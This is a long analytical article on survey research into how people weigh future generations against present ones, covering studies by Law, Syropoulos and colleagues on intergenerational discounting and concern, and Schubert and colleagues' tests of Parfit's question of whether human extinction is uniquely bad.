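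The averages also leave out many respondents, because anyone who chose the present person at every level of certainty had no switching point. In the one-person experiment, the comparison across the four dates used only 154 of the 489 people. Law et al. also reversed the task, fixing the future rescue at 50% and varying the certainty of the present one, and that version kept 358 people. On average, they treated a 36.5% chance of saving someone now as equal to a 50% chance of saving someone in 100 years. For someone in 100,000 years, the figure was 21.8%. These answers imply that one present life is worth about 1.4 lives in 100 years or 2.3 lives in 100,000 years, both far below 45.

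Respondents may also not believe the odds in a question, even when it presents them as certain. Few people can seriously imagine a programme with a known 50% chance of saving a particular person 100,000 years from now. If respondents privately lowered that figure, some of their remaining preference for the present still reflects doubt that the programme would work. They may doubt, for example, that governments will keep long-term promises.

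Law et al. also considered the opposite possibility, that people already favour the present and mention uncertainty to justify it. In later experiments they varied how certain it seemed that an action would help the future, then measured concern for future people and support for policies to protect them. They concluded that beliefs about certainty affect concern for the future, and not the other way round. Uncertainty therefore seems to be a cause of the preference for the present, though not the only one.

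### Closeness to people instead of closeness in time

People may favour the present partly because they feel closer to living people. This would be a *social bias*, a tendency to care less about others the more socially distant they seem, and people would show a similar bias towards a stranger alive today. On this view, the date matters only because it makes future people strangers.

People's preference for having pleasures sooner is mostly about their own experiences. Caruso and colleagues found in 2008 that the preference disappeared when people thought about the timing of events for someone else, and Greene, Latham and colleagues found in 2021 that it became much weaker. Greene, Latham and colleagues also found that it weakened for events that are good or bad for someone who doesn't experience them, such as a friend talking about you behind your back. The argument is that this kind of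 impatience should therefore have little influence on choices about future generations, which concern other people.

Impatience also seems to depend on how long a wait feels. Suppose you can have one biscuit now or two in ten hours, but will spend those hours unconscious. You won't feel the wait that made one biscuit tempting. Nobody experiences the wait for something that happens after their death, so a preference for helping people in 50 years over people in 150 can't be a reluctance to wait.

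Caring less about people merely because they live later seems morally arbitrary, but caring less about them because they are less close to us does not, at least to those who accept that people may favour their own families. If both explanations fit the survey answers, the one based on closeness makes respondents look more reasonable.

The argument gives evidence against impatience, but that doesn't establish social bias as the reason for the preference. Closeness can be used to explain almost any result. It can explain both why parents in America favoured the present (their children are alive now) and why parents in Britain were less likely to favour their own generation (their children belong to the next one).

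A better test would keep the date the same and change only how close people feel to those living then. *Discounting Beyond Death* comes close to this with an online questionnaire that asked 138 people to distribute welfare among their own descendants and among future generations in general. They distributed it differently in the two cases. Respondents may have cared less about each successive generation until its members were effectively strangers, and then stopped discounting. The sample is too small for much confidence.

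Law et al.'s results are mixed on whether discounting stops once everyone is a stranger. When they fixed the future rescue at 50%, each tenfold increase in distance had a smaller effect than the one before. When they fixed the present rescue, each increase had a larger effect than the one before if the future rescue would save one person, and a smaller effect if it would save ten. In every version, people still favoured the present significantly more when the future rescue was 100,000 years away than when it was 10,000 years away, although nobody feels personally close to people at either date. Disbelief in such distant rescues or a weak preference for earlier dates could explain that result.

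### Whether one format reveals the true preference

People differ in every question format. Some favour the present: 47% of Americans preferred saving 100 lives now to saving 7,000 in a century, and 13% of Britons chose policy A even when an equal split was available. Others favour the future, including about a quarter of Britons, who chose a policy that would do nothing for their own generation. The typical person's view appears to depend on the format, with one life now valued the same as 45 later lives in one, the same as 1.2 in another, and every generation treated alike in a third.

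None of these answers should be treated as people's true preference. When people choose between saving lives at two dates, they have to say what they would sacrifice, but their answers can also reflect doubts about whether a rescue would succeed and hopes that technology will save people anyway. Questions about sharing rescues between generations remove the sacrifice but bring in fairness and family feeling. Law et al. came closest to isolating the value of a future life because they stated the chances of success, but their respondents hardly reacted to a tenfold change in the number of lives.

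Suppose a government agency estimates that a programme has a 50% chance of saving 200 people in 100 years. It counts this as 100 expected lives, then divides by the American median of 45 to get about two present lives. If respondents had already allowed for the chance that programmes fail, the agency has counted that risk twice. Someone who values every life equally would put the programme at 100 lives. The agency can't tell from the surveys how much of the gap between 2 and 100 reflects a lower value on future people.

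## How far into the future moral concern reaches, and what extends it

When a question trades lives now against lives later, respondents have to sacrifice someone. Psychologists more often ask how much people care about those who will live at different times. A respondent might rate, from 0 to 10, her obligation to people living 100 years from now and to people living 1,000 years from now. She can give both groups a 10 without sacrificing anyone.

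Ratings of moral obligation can't be converted into trade-offs between lives, or trade-offs into ratings. Someone who rates her obligation to living people at 10 and to people a century from now at 8 has not agreed to let 100 people die today so that 130 can live later. A willingness to trade lives also doesn't show where concern ends. A person who discounts lives at a constant 3.9% a year, the American median rate for a century, never gives a future life a weight of exactly zero, so she could truthfully answer in a survey that her concern for future people has no time limit. She would still want about 430 billion lives saved 700 years from now in exchange for one saved today.

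Some surveys fall in between. They give each respondent 100 "moral concern points" to divide among several groups. The points aren't worth anything, but respondents have to set priorities because giving more to one group leaves less for the others. Psychologists call this a *zero-sum* measure.

Most of this research comes from one group of psychologists, including Kyle Fiore Law, Stylianos Syropoulos and Liane Young, who also worked on *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*. They recruit most of their respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to fill in surveys. Agreement between their papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

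### How concern falls with distance

In *Moral Future-Thinking* (2024), Law, Syropoulos and colleagues ran five studies with 1,652 people in total. The further in the future people would live, the less concern and obligation respondents felt towards them, and the less willing respondents were to help. Respondents who could picture the future vividly reported more concern for it, as did those who agreed with *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority.

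Concern fell more steeply for people who were socially close to the respondent than for socially distant people, and more steeply for humans than for animals and nature. This gives some support to the idea that a later date matters mainly because it turns people into strangers, since distance in time by itself should reduce concern for strangers about as much as for friends. But strangers and animals usually start with lower ratings, so they have less room to fall. *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting* (2026) adds correlational evidence for the same idea. How steeply people discount others by social distance predicted their treatment of future generations better than how steeply they discount by time, although both mattered.

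Some of the decline may also come from showing respondents several dates side by side. The psychologists Matthew Coleman and David DeSteno avoided this by showing each person only one date. According to Nautilus' *Yes, We Can Care About People Who Don't Exist Yet* (2024), they asked more than 1,000 people to consider someone with a broken ankle or breathing problems, either now or 25 years from now. People accepted that pain is the same whenever it occurs, but still cared less about the future pain.

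In another of their experiments, about 2,500 people could give up to $20 to the Clean Air Task Force, a nonprofit that fights pollution, and keep the rest. Participants told that their money would help people 200 years from now gave less than those told it would help people today. The researchers carried out only five participants' choices, so giving away the full $20 cost a person about four cents on average. Some participants may also have doubted that anyone could know what a donation would do in 200 years.

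Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025), in *Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence*, asked 903 people how far they agreed with seven statements about protecting future generations 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 years ahead. Each person answered for all four dates in random order. People's first answers, given before they had seen any other date, showed almost exactly the same agreement for all four.

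The two results are compatible if, as in the beta-delta model, people distinguish mainly between now and later. The studies may also have measured different things. Coleman and DeSteno measured how much people felt for someone in pain. The seven statements were so easy to agree with that average scores were near the top of the scale at every date, which left little room for a difference.

### How many generations people say should count

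The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, Confederacy has a principle that every decision should take account of the seventh generation ahead. In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (2025), Law, Syropoulos and colleagues tested how far Americans agree. They ran five studies with 3,876 people and published their plans before collecting the data. They defined a generation as everyone born within a 25-year period, so the seventh begins 175 years from now.

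In the first study, about 600 people typed in how many future generations "we" should have in mind when making collective decisions. About 20% of them had shown strong and equal concern for the near and far future on a separate questionnaire, and their average answer was 19 generations. The other 80% averaged nine, or about 225 years. When another group of about 600 answered the same question about government legislation, the equally concerned minority averaged 14 generations and the majority averaged eight.

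Answers varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to what a typical person answered. Among the majority, the standard deviation was about 17 in both studies, roughly twice the average. Nobody could answer below zero, so a few people must have given very large numbers. If 95 people in every 100 had answered five generations and the other five had answered 84, the average would be nine and the standard deviation 17, almost what Law and colleagues found. The real answers were surely more varied, but the typical respondent probably named fewer than nine generations. The paper gives only averages in its text and shows medians only on its charts.

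The wording may also have raised the answers. Both questions began by calling the obligation to protect the world for future generations "a universal value that most people share", and added that people differ only over how many generations to consider. A respondent who answered zero would be rejecting a value she had just read that most people share. The studies therefore can't show how many Americans think future generations should not count at all.

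Two further studies covered 100 generations in blocks of five. One asked people to rate their moral obligation to each block, and the other asked them to divide 100 points. On average, answers fell close to zero after about 50 generations, or 1,250 years. In the second study, people gave more than half of the points to the present generation.

The last study used the *Moral Expansiveness Scale*, a diagram of nested circles. Respondents placed the present generation and each of the next 50 in the inner circle of moral concern (3 points), the outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside the moral boundary (0). Among the majority, the average score stayed above 1 for the first seven generations and fell to 0.92 for the eighth.

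Law and colleagues liken this to the seventh generation principle, but the match depends on drawing the line at an average score of 1. The eighth generation averaged 0.92, probably because some people placed it outside the boundary while others placed it in the outer circle, so the average doesn't mean that people stop caring at that generation. When Law and colleagues counted every generation that received any concern, the figure was about 30.

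### What Americans guess about each other

Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (*Futures*), dropped the sentence about a universal value. They surveyed two groups of 499 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, race and political affiliation. The first group gave their own views, using the same diagram for moral concern and a number from 0 to 50 for the other questions. The second group guessed what the average American would say.

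| Question | Own view, in generations | Guess about other Americans |
|---|---|---|
| When does moral concern end? | 28.1 | 21.1 |
| How many should count in collective decisions? | 16.8 | 13.3 |
| How many should count in legislation? | 15.6 | 12.6 |

Dropping the sentence did not lower the answers. The average for collective decisions was 17 generations, compared with about 11 for the whole sample in the earlier study, even though nobody could now answer more than 50. The diagram itself may have raised the answers, because 17 may seem small to someone who has just sorted 50 generations into circles.

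The average of 28 generations, or about 700 years, is also typical of few people. The standard deviation was 21, compared with about 14 if answers had been spread evenly between 0 and 50 and about 25 if everyone had answered either 0 or 50. Many people must therefore have answered near one end or the other, so their concern either ended after a few generations or lasted to the end of the list.

Law and colleagues call the gap between the two columns *pluralistic ignorance*, the mistaken belief that one's own view is unusual. In an article for The Conversation, Law and Syropoulos argue that this could keep people silent. Someone might favour better protection against pandemics but say nothing because she assumes that most Americans don't care about the long-term consequences.

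The gap is modest, between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation, and ignorance isn't the only possible cause. People guessing about "the average American" may picture a typical one, so their guesses could be close to the median but below the average, which is raised by the many people who answered 50. People may also exaggerate their own concern in surveys but judge other people's more realistically.

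### Less concern than for strangers, animals and plants

In the 15 studies described in *Future generations hold the lowest moral standing* (2026), people gave future generations less moral concern than they gave to groups of living people outside their own circle, animals and plants. This was true whether concern was unlimited or zero-sum.

That result is compatible with concern that lasts for 28 generations, because it measures how strong concern for future people is compared with concern for others, rather than how far into the future it reaches. A respondent can place people 700 years from now in the fringes of her circle and strangers, dogs and forests nearer the centre. The diagram in the *Futures* survey contained only generations, so respondents never had to compare people 700 years ahead with a living stranger or an animal.

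Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, asked about 600 Americans to divide 100 points among family, friends, strangers, nature and future people. On average, participants gave 66 points to family, friends and acquaintances, 15 to animals and plants, and 11 to strangers and people in need, leaving at most nine for people not yet born.

Part of this gap comes from the layout of the list, which had three entries for animals and plants but only two for future generations. Strangers and people in need received about 5.4 points per entry, animals and plants 4.9, and future generations at most 4.4. Future generations still came last, though not by much, while each entry for family and friends received more than 16.

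### The impartial minority

Most people care less about people who will live further in the future, but some care about far-future people as much as near-future people. Syropoulos and colleagues call this *impartial intergenerational beneficence*. They developed a questionnaire to measure it, based on two books about longtermism, and tested it in eight studies with 6,866 people. About 20% of respondents met this standard.

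The final version has seven statements, including one about the importance of reducing the risk of human extinction. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 0 to 100 for futures 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years ahead. To count as impartial, a person must score above 75 for the nearest date and no lower for any later date.

In three of the studies on the seventh generation, 20%, 16% and 23% of people met this standard. The researchers give the range as 20% to 25% in one of their papers and 3% to 20% in another.

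The test doesn't fully measure impartiality. Its nearest date is 1,000 years away, so participants don't weigh future people against living ones. A person can also agree just as strongly that people in the years 3000 and 1,000,000 deserve protection without thinking society should spend equally on both groups. Anyone who sets every slider to 100 passes, whether out of conviction or haste. In the studies comparing future people with animals, plants and living outsiders, even the impartial minority showed less concern for future generations.

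The questionnaire does seem to pick out people who differ in other ways. According to Law and colleagues, those who pass give more to charities that help future people, are more willing to do mentally demanding tasks to raise money for them, and are more concerned about threats to human survival. *Caring for Present and Future Generations Alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) found that people with strong longtermist beliefs also cared more about living strangers and about nature, contrary to some critics' argument that caring about the far future comes at the expense of people alive now. This correlation can't show that concern for the future makes people kinder to the living, because both could come from a general readiness to care, or to report caring in a survey.

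### How people judge those who help the far future

Most people say that future generations matter, but they don't seem to admire those who put far-future people first. In a preprint called *What we owe the present*, Law, Syropoulos, Young and Brendan Bo O'Connor asked people to judge acts of help. People tended to rate helping many people in the far future as morally worse than helping fewer people closer to the present, according to Law and colleagues' summary in their paper on the seventh generation.

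People saw someone who did the most good for the far future as less moral, less trustworthy, and a worse leader and friend than someone who helped people nearer in time. They also chose the far-future helper less often as a partner in economic games that depend on cooperation. The impartial minority, however, rated those who helped the far future as more moral and more trustworthy.

Respondents may have read the choice as a sign of how the helper would treat them. A friend who passes over people in need today to help strangers in 500 years might also pass over you. Or respondents may have doubted that the help would work, in which case they may have been criticising the helper's judgment and not her concern for the future.

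These reactions suggest that Americans may not simply be underestimating each other's concern for future people. A person who expects to lose friends by putting the far future first may be right, even if most of those friends say that the next nine generations should count. The friends can favour taking future people into account and still disapprove of anyone who does so at the expense of the living. Law and colleagues caution that people may express more concern in a survey than they would act on if it required a sacrifice.

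### Exercises that increase concern

Psychologists have tried to increase concern for future people with short writing exercises. The most tested uses a thought experiment from the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. People imagine that they drop a glass bottle on a hiking trail and hear a child who will soon walk there, and they say whether they would pick up the pieces. They then read that it doesn't matter whether the child will cut herself in a week, a decade or a century, and that future lives are worth as much as present ones. Finally, they spend two or three minutes writing about what they can do for future people.

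In a second exercise, people imagine that a new American law requires governments to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. They play the head of a committee for future generations and write a short speech about its goals.

The table gives the effect of each exercise in standard deviations, compared with people who did no exercise. "General concern" is the average score on the seven-statement questionnaire, and "concern compared with others" was measured with the diagram or the 100 points.

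| Exercise and respondents | General concern | Concern compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Thought experiment, Americans, diagram | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Committee, Americans, diagram | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Thought experiment, Americans, 100 points | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Committee, Americans, 100 points | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Thought experiment, five countries, 100 points | 0.28 | 0.11 |

These effects are small. If the effect is 0.3 and scores follow a bell curve, a random person who did the exercise will score higher than a random person who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the exercise had no effect.

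The committee results are also less certain than they look. Law and colleagues assigned people to the three groups at random, so each group should have had about a third of the participants. The committee group had only 28% in the first experiment and 26% in the second, probably because some people quit when they had to write a speech. If those who quit cared less about the future than those who stayed, the committee group would have scored higher than the control group even if the exercise had no effect.

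The five-country study covered 5,605 people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The thought experiment led participants to give future generations one more point, up from about ten. The increase was statistically significant in three of the five countries. As in the American study with points, participants gave fewer points to family and friends, but not to strangers or nature.

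In the 2025 study of the seventh generation, the same thought experiment seemed to have a much larger effect. The reach of people's concern grew from 250 years to 1,000, though the effect on each measure was about a third of a standard deviation. The jump is probably so large because the researchers defined reach as the point where average concern drops below 1. Average concern declines slowly after the first few generations, so a small increase in every score moves that point far into the future.

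The exercises also make it obvious what answer the researchers hope for. Respondents read that harm is harm whenever it occurs and write a short essay on how to help future people before saying how much they care about them. The control group answers without any preparation. Law and colleagues accept that this could make people say what they think is expected, but reply that the usual pressure works in the other direction, since many people think it misguided to put the future first. They also cite *Longtermist education interventions increase concern for and action to protect future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024), in which similar exercises increased donations to charities that help future people. Donations are better evidence than ratings because donors gave up money.

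### Vivid imagination and spare resources

In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (2024), Coleman and DeSteno studied emotion rather than argument. They explain that people imagine the future more vaguely than the present, which weakens their emotional response to it. People may also expect an event to feel less intense in the future than it would now. In an experiment with more than 1,100 people, vividly imagining the suffering of future people removed the gap in empathy between present and future. This agrees with the finding in *Moral Future-Thinking* that people with more vivid images of the future care more about it. Vivid imagining may not help much with dates thousands of years away, which few people can picture in detail.

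Having more resources may also make people more generous to future generations. In a study described in *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern*, 1,264 Americans received randomly assigned amounts of resources, and those who received more gave more to future generations. Among 144 countries, the poorer and more unequal ones scored lower on indices of concern for future generations and far-sighted policy.

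The five-country study points the other way, at least on stated concern. Without any exercise, respondents in the Philippines and Argentina expressed more concern for future generations than those in Australia and the United Kingdom. Both findings could be right, because far-sighted policies cost money and expressing concern does not. The ratings may also not be comparable, because statistical tests only partly supported the assumption that people in different countries understand the questionnaire the same way.

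Nobody has yet shown that the exercises have lasting effects. Law and colleagues measured concern right after the writing task, and in both of their 2025 papers on the thought experiment they leave lasting effects to future research. An increase of one point in 100 a few minutes after writing an essay could easily be gone by the next day. Still, a brief prompt can change the answer people give on the spot, and mentioning long-term consequences also affects how bad they judge human extinction to be.

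## Whether people judge extinction to be uniquely bad

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. How much worse people think it is than a disaster that kills most of humanity therefore depends partly on how much they care about people who would never be born.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before. He asked whether the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war or between the 99% war and extinction. He thought most people would choose the first, but he believed the second was "very much greater".

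His reason was how long humanity could still last. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If 1% of today's population survived a war, about 80 million people would be left to rebuild and most of human history could still lie ahead, whereas a war that killed everyone would rule out that future.

Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total amount of happiness, would object to the loss of future happiness. The second group cares little about that total but values science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and thinks that the greatest achievements are still to come. So a person can agree with Parfit without believing that each additional happy person makes the world better.

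Extinction is *uniquely bad*, in the sense used here, if the final step is worse than the step to near-extinction.

### Putting the question to the public

People cited Parfit's prediction for 35 years without testing it, until Schubert, Caviola and Faber did so in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 143 (78%) said it would.

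They then changed Parfit's wording in three ways. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because people have warm feelings about the word "peace". They replaced "a nuclear war" with "a catastrophe" because they saw no reason to specify the cause. They also lowered the death toll in the smaller catastrophe from 99% to 80% to make it more believable that humanity could recover.

The lower toll also narrows the gap between the two steps. The step to near-extinction kills 99 times as many people as the final step when the toll is 99%, but only four times as many when it is 80%. Anyone who simply counts deaths will judge the step to near-extinction worse in both cases. With Parfit's original numbers, the researchers might well have found even fewer people who thought extinction uniquely bad.

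Respondents first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Only those who put no catastrophe first and 100% deaths last continued to the second stage. They saw the outcomes again and said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% deaths or the one between 80% and 100% deaths.

The main study had 1,251 British respondents from the survey website Prolific, whom the researchers assigned at random to five versions of the question. The control version described the outcomes in one short sentence each. The other versions changed it as follows:

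- **Zebras:** the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- **Sterilisation:** the catastrophe leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, and kills nobody.
- **Reminder:** the outcomes are the same as in the control, but a short text asks people to consider the long-term consequences. It explains that humanity could have a long future if it survives, even after a catastrophe that kills many people, and would have none if it went extinct.
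- **Utopia:** if humanity survives, it eventually enjoys a very long future that is better than today "in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. After the 80% catastrophe it first recovers to its original size. If everyone dies, all human knowledge and culture are lost.

The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students. They also gave those two versions to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. An *existential risk* is a threat of extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. They recruited these people through social media groups on existential risk and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

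The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
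| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they read the plain version. Among the public and the students, every other version significantly raised the share who judged extinction uniquely bad, except the sterilisation version in the American sample. That version raised the share by ten points, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance 5.9% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. The rise among people devoted to reducing existential risk was also not significant, but only 65 of them reached the second question and there was little room for a rise.

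(For the zebra version, Schubert and colleagues print the same test statistic, 8.82, for both countries. It matches the American counts, but the British counts give about 20. If this is a misprint, the British effect is stronger than the paper suggests.)

### What each version changes

People may choose the step to near-extinction because they feel strongly about its victims, or because they give little thought to the future that extinction would destroy. The researchers designed the zebra and sterilisation versions to weaken feelings for the victims, and the reminder and utopia versions to strengthen concern for the lost future.

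The zebra version rests on the assumption that people feel less for an individual zebra than for an individual human but still care whether the species survives. More people judged extinction uniquely bad in this version than in the human one. However, many people value wild animals mainly as species, so the change to zebras probably affects how much they care about the species as well as its members. The result alone is therefore not enough to conclude that feelings for human victims drive the answers about humans.

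The sterilisation version is a better test because it is still about humans. If everyone became sterile, humanity would die out within about a century, but nobody would die early. Yet 53% of the British respondents and 71% of the Americans thought the step to near-extinction was greater, so deaths can't fully explain the majority's answer. People may have counted everyone made sterile as a victim, and the step to near-extinction sterilises four times as many people as the step from there to extinction.

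People may also have just subtracted the numbers, since every version included or implied them. Going from 0 to 80 is a bigger change than going from 80 to 100, whatever the numbers measure. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The reminder raised the share by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in America. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the research, Schubert (2018) said that the reminder added no real information and only pointed to conclusions that people could have drawn for themselves. That is almost right, but the text also told people that recovery from the smaller catastrophe was possible, which some might have doubted. Someone who expects civilisation to collapse for good once 80% of people are dead could choose the step to near-extinction without overlooking anything, because she has reason to think that this step destroys most of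 the future too.

The utopia version changes several things at once by promising recovery and a future that is both very long and extraordinarily happy. In the talk, Schubert called it a very strong manipulation and said that a weaker one might persuade fewer people. But in both countries, the share who judged extinction uniquely bad was 27 percentage points higher than with the reminder alone, which suggests that people care how good the future would be. In the first American survey, people who expected a better future also tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. On average, respondents expected the future to be only slightly better than the present (4.48 on a scale where 4 meant equally good). In the talk, Schubert mentioned a preliminary study in which people expected it to be slightly worse.

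### Ignoring the future and discounting it

Someone who discounts future lives counts them but gives them less weight, while someone who ignores them leaves them out of the calculation. Both may choose the step to near-extinction, but they should respond differently to a reminder about future lives, which gives only the person who ignored them something new to weigh.

If the reminder did nothing more than remind people of the future, its effect therefore suggests that between a fifth and a quarter of respondents would have overlooked the future without it. Overlooking the future can't be the whole explanation, because half of the British respondents and three-fifths of the Americans still chose the step to near-extinction after reading the reminder. Some of them may have been discounting the future, and we can calculate how heavily they would need to discount it.

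The world has about 8 billion people. A catastrophe that kills 80% of them causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the remaining 20% adds 1.6 billion. If only deaths count, the first loss is worse by 4.8 billion deaths. But extinction also prevents all later births. If preventing a birth is as bad as causing a death, extinction is uniquely bad when the discounted number of prevented births exceeds 4.8 billion.

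Suppose also that there would otherwise have been 130 million births a year for ever, which is roughly the current number. With no discounting at all, they would pass 4.8 billion in 37 years. With a constant discount rate r, the births in all future years add up to

130 million/(1 + r) + 130 million/(1 + r)² + … = 130 million/r

This equals 4.8 billion when r is about 2.7%. The next table gives the total at several other rates.

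| Yearly discount rate | Weight of all prevented births | Greater step |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 billion | To near-extinction |
| 3.9% (American median over a century) | 3.3 billion | To near-extinction |
| 2.7% | 4.8 billion | Equal |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 8.7 billion | To extinction |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 130 billion | To extinction |

The threshold depends on the assumed number of births. A stable population of 8 billion with an average lifespan of 73 years has only about 110 million births a year, which would lower the threshold to 2.3%. The threshold also depends on Schubert and colleagues' choice of 80%. With Parfit's 99% instead, prevented births would have to outweigh 7.8 billion deaths, and the threshold would be about 1.7%.

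A person who discounted at a constant 3.9% would thus agree with the majority even if she counted every future birth. But the American surveys of the 1990s found that discount rates fall as the delay grows, and how they fall can reverse the answer. The beta-delta curve that fits the medians best, with β at 0.42 and a yearly rate of 3%, gives the prevented births a total weight of only 1.8 billion. Under the other curve, in which one life now equals t^0.8 lives in t years, the total has no upper limit, so the prevented births would outweigh any number of deaths if humanity lasted long enough. On these assumptions, their weight would pass 4.8 billion after about 39,000 years. Surveys about the next 100 years can't show which curve people follow over the next 39,000.

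All of these figures leave out the births that the smaller catastrophe would also prevent. If 80% of people died, births would probably fall by about 80% too, to 26 million a year, so the step to near-extinction would prevent the other 104 million a year. If the population never recovered, that step would be worse than the step from there to extinction at every discount rate, because it would cause more of the deaths and prevent more of the births. If the population grew back at 1% a year, recovery would take about 160 years, and extinction would be uniquely bad only at discount rates below roughly 0.7%. Even a fairly low discount rate would then support the majority's answer.

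The risk that humanity will die out anyway works much like a discount rate, since it makes later births less certain. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic analysis, compares this risk with the ordinary risk of dying. In its model, extinction risk always makes people more impatient, whereas having children can partly make up for the risk of one's own death. People die at different times, which keeps the species going. But belief in a high risk of extinction can't explain much of the majority's answer. To reach the 2.7% threshold through risk alone, someone would have to believe humanity had a 93% chance of dying out within a century. The median guess among Americans surveyed for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) was 5%.

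Parfit's view requires a discount rate near zero, and he argued for one. At 5% a year, he wrote, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 400 years, which he called outrageous. The correct number is about 300 million, but this barely weakens his objection. He accepted that people should give less weight to predictions that are more likely to be wrong, but he thought it was a mistake to treat a less likely death as less important.

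### How much weight the answers can bear

Schubert and colleagues asked the main question only of people who ranked the outcomes as expected, which excluded 44 of the 257 respondents in the British control group. If those 44 had been asked too, the share of the group who thought extinction uniquely bad would have been between 19%, if none of them had thought so, and 37%, if all of them had. Either way, most of the group would have chosen the step to near-extinction.

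The result for Oxford students is less secure. A third of the control group, 34 of 99, dropped out at the ranking question, so the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 59%. Asked about such people after his talk, Schubert said that some answers on online platforms are always hard to understand and that he wouldn't make much of them. That is reasonable for a tenth of an online sample, the proportion he gave in the talk, but less convincing for a third of a group of Oxford students. Some of them may have thought that surviving a catastrophe that kills 80% of people would be worse than dying in one that kills everybody, and others that the planet would be better off without humans. These are real opinions about extinction, and people who hold them would not call it uniquely bad.

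Dropout rates also differed between the versions, but this does not account for the effects. Among all the British respondents who started each version, 19% found extinction uniquely bad in the control, 39% after the reminder and 67% in the utopia version.

The respondents were also unrepresentative of the public. Only 35% of the British sample were women, and the average age was 37. Online panels are good for comparing randomly assigned groups, as the researchers did here, but less reliable for estimating what share of a country's people hold a view.

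The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, raised similar doubts in an Effective Altruism Forum comment on *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. It said the comment was based on a quick skim, and it later decided not to commission an evaluation of the study. Its main objection was to the utopia version, which it compared to leading a witness. People read at length how wonderful the future would be and then say whether losing it would be terrible, so they may agree just to be agreeable. The Unjournal still accepted that people are at least not very resistant to the argument.

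The reminder is open to a milder form of the same objection. It has several sentences about humanity's future and none about the people who die. When an audience member asked, Schubert said the team hadn't tried a version that emphasised suffering. If a paragraph about the victims lowered the share as much as the reminder raised it, people would probably be giving more weight to whatever they had just read about. If it made no difference, because people already had the victims in mind, that would support the view that they overlook the future in particular.

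In a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concluded that people's views on extinction may be relatively unstable. He noted that small changes in wording affect answers throughout psychology, and suggested that the effects may be especially large here because the questions are hard and few people have thought about them.

No independent team seems to have repeated the question about the three outcomes. Schubert and colleagues ran the American and Oxford studies, along with five supplementary ones. Coleman and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original, ran the closest follow-up but asked different questions. About 69% of Americans in 2022, 70% of Chinese respondents in 2023 and 66% of Americans in 2024 said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. The earlier study found 78%, but people could answer only "bad" or "not bad". Coleman and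 colleagues let people answer "neither good nor bad", and between 21% and 27% did, so the lower figures don't show that people have become less worried.

Better data may come from *The End of the World*, a project at the American research institute ORI that will include nationally representative surveys about extinction. The National Science Foundation funds the project, which runs until April 2028.

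### An oversight or a defensible view

Matthew Warren, summarising the study for the British Psychological Society, wrote that cognitive biases may partly explain why people do so little about the risk of extinction. Schubert and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the majority's answers don't necessarily reflect people's considered views, and that people might agree more with Parfit if they thought about the question for longer.

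Besides the reminder, their evidence for this is that people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The test consists of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, so a high score suggests a person stops to check. The link was weak in the American sample, with an odds ratio of 1.2. The paper gives 1.6 for the British sample, but the coefficient printed beside it, 0.15, corresponds to about 1.2. A correlation of this size could easily come from something else, such as education or having heard the argument before.

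The people devoted to reducing existential risk are a similar case. Schubert and colleagues treat their answers as a sign that the question measures something that affects behaviour, and suggest that thinking extinction uniquely bad may lead people to work on preventing it. But many of these people have probably read Parfit or someone who repeats his argument, and may have learned the answer after choosing the cause, or at the same time. Only 28 people in this group completed the control version.

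Alternatively, many people may hold a considered view that puts existing people first. On this view, a catastrophe is bad because of what it does to those who live through it or die in it. People who are never born lose nothing, because they never exist to be worse off. The step to near-extinction is then worse than the step from there to extinction, because the first kills 6.4 billion people and the second is bad mainly because it kills 1.6 billion. People can reach this ranking without discounting or making a mistake.

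Someone who holds this view can still think the future matters. She can support storing nuclear waste safely, because people will exist in the future whatever we do about the waste, and unsafe storage would hurt them. But she denies that we have a similar reason to make sure that future people exist.

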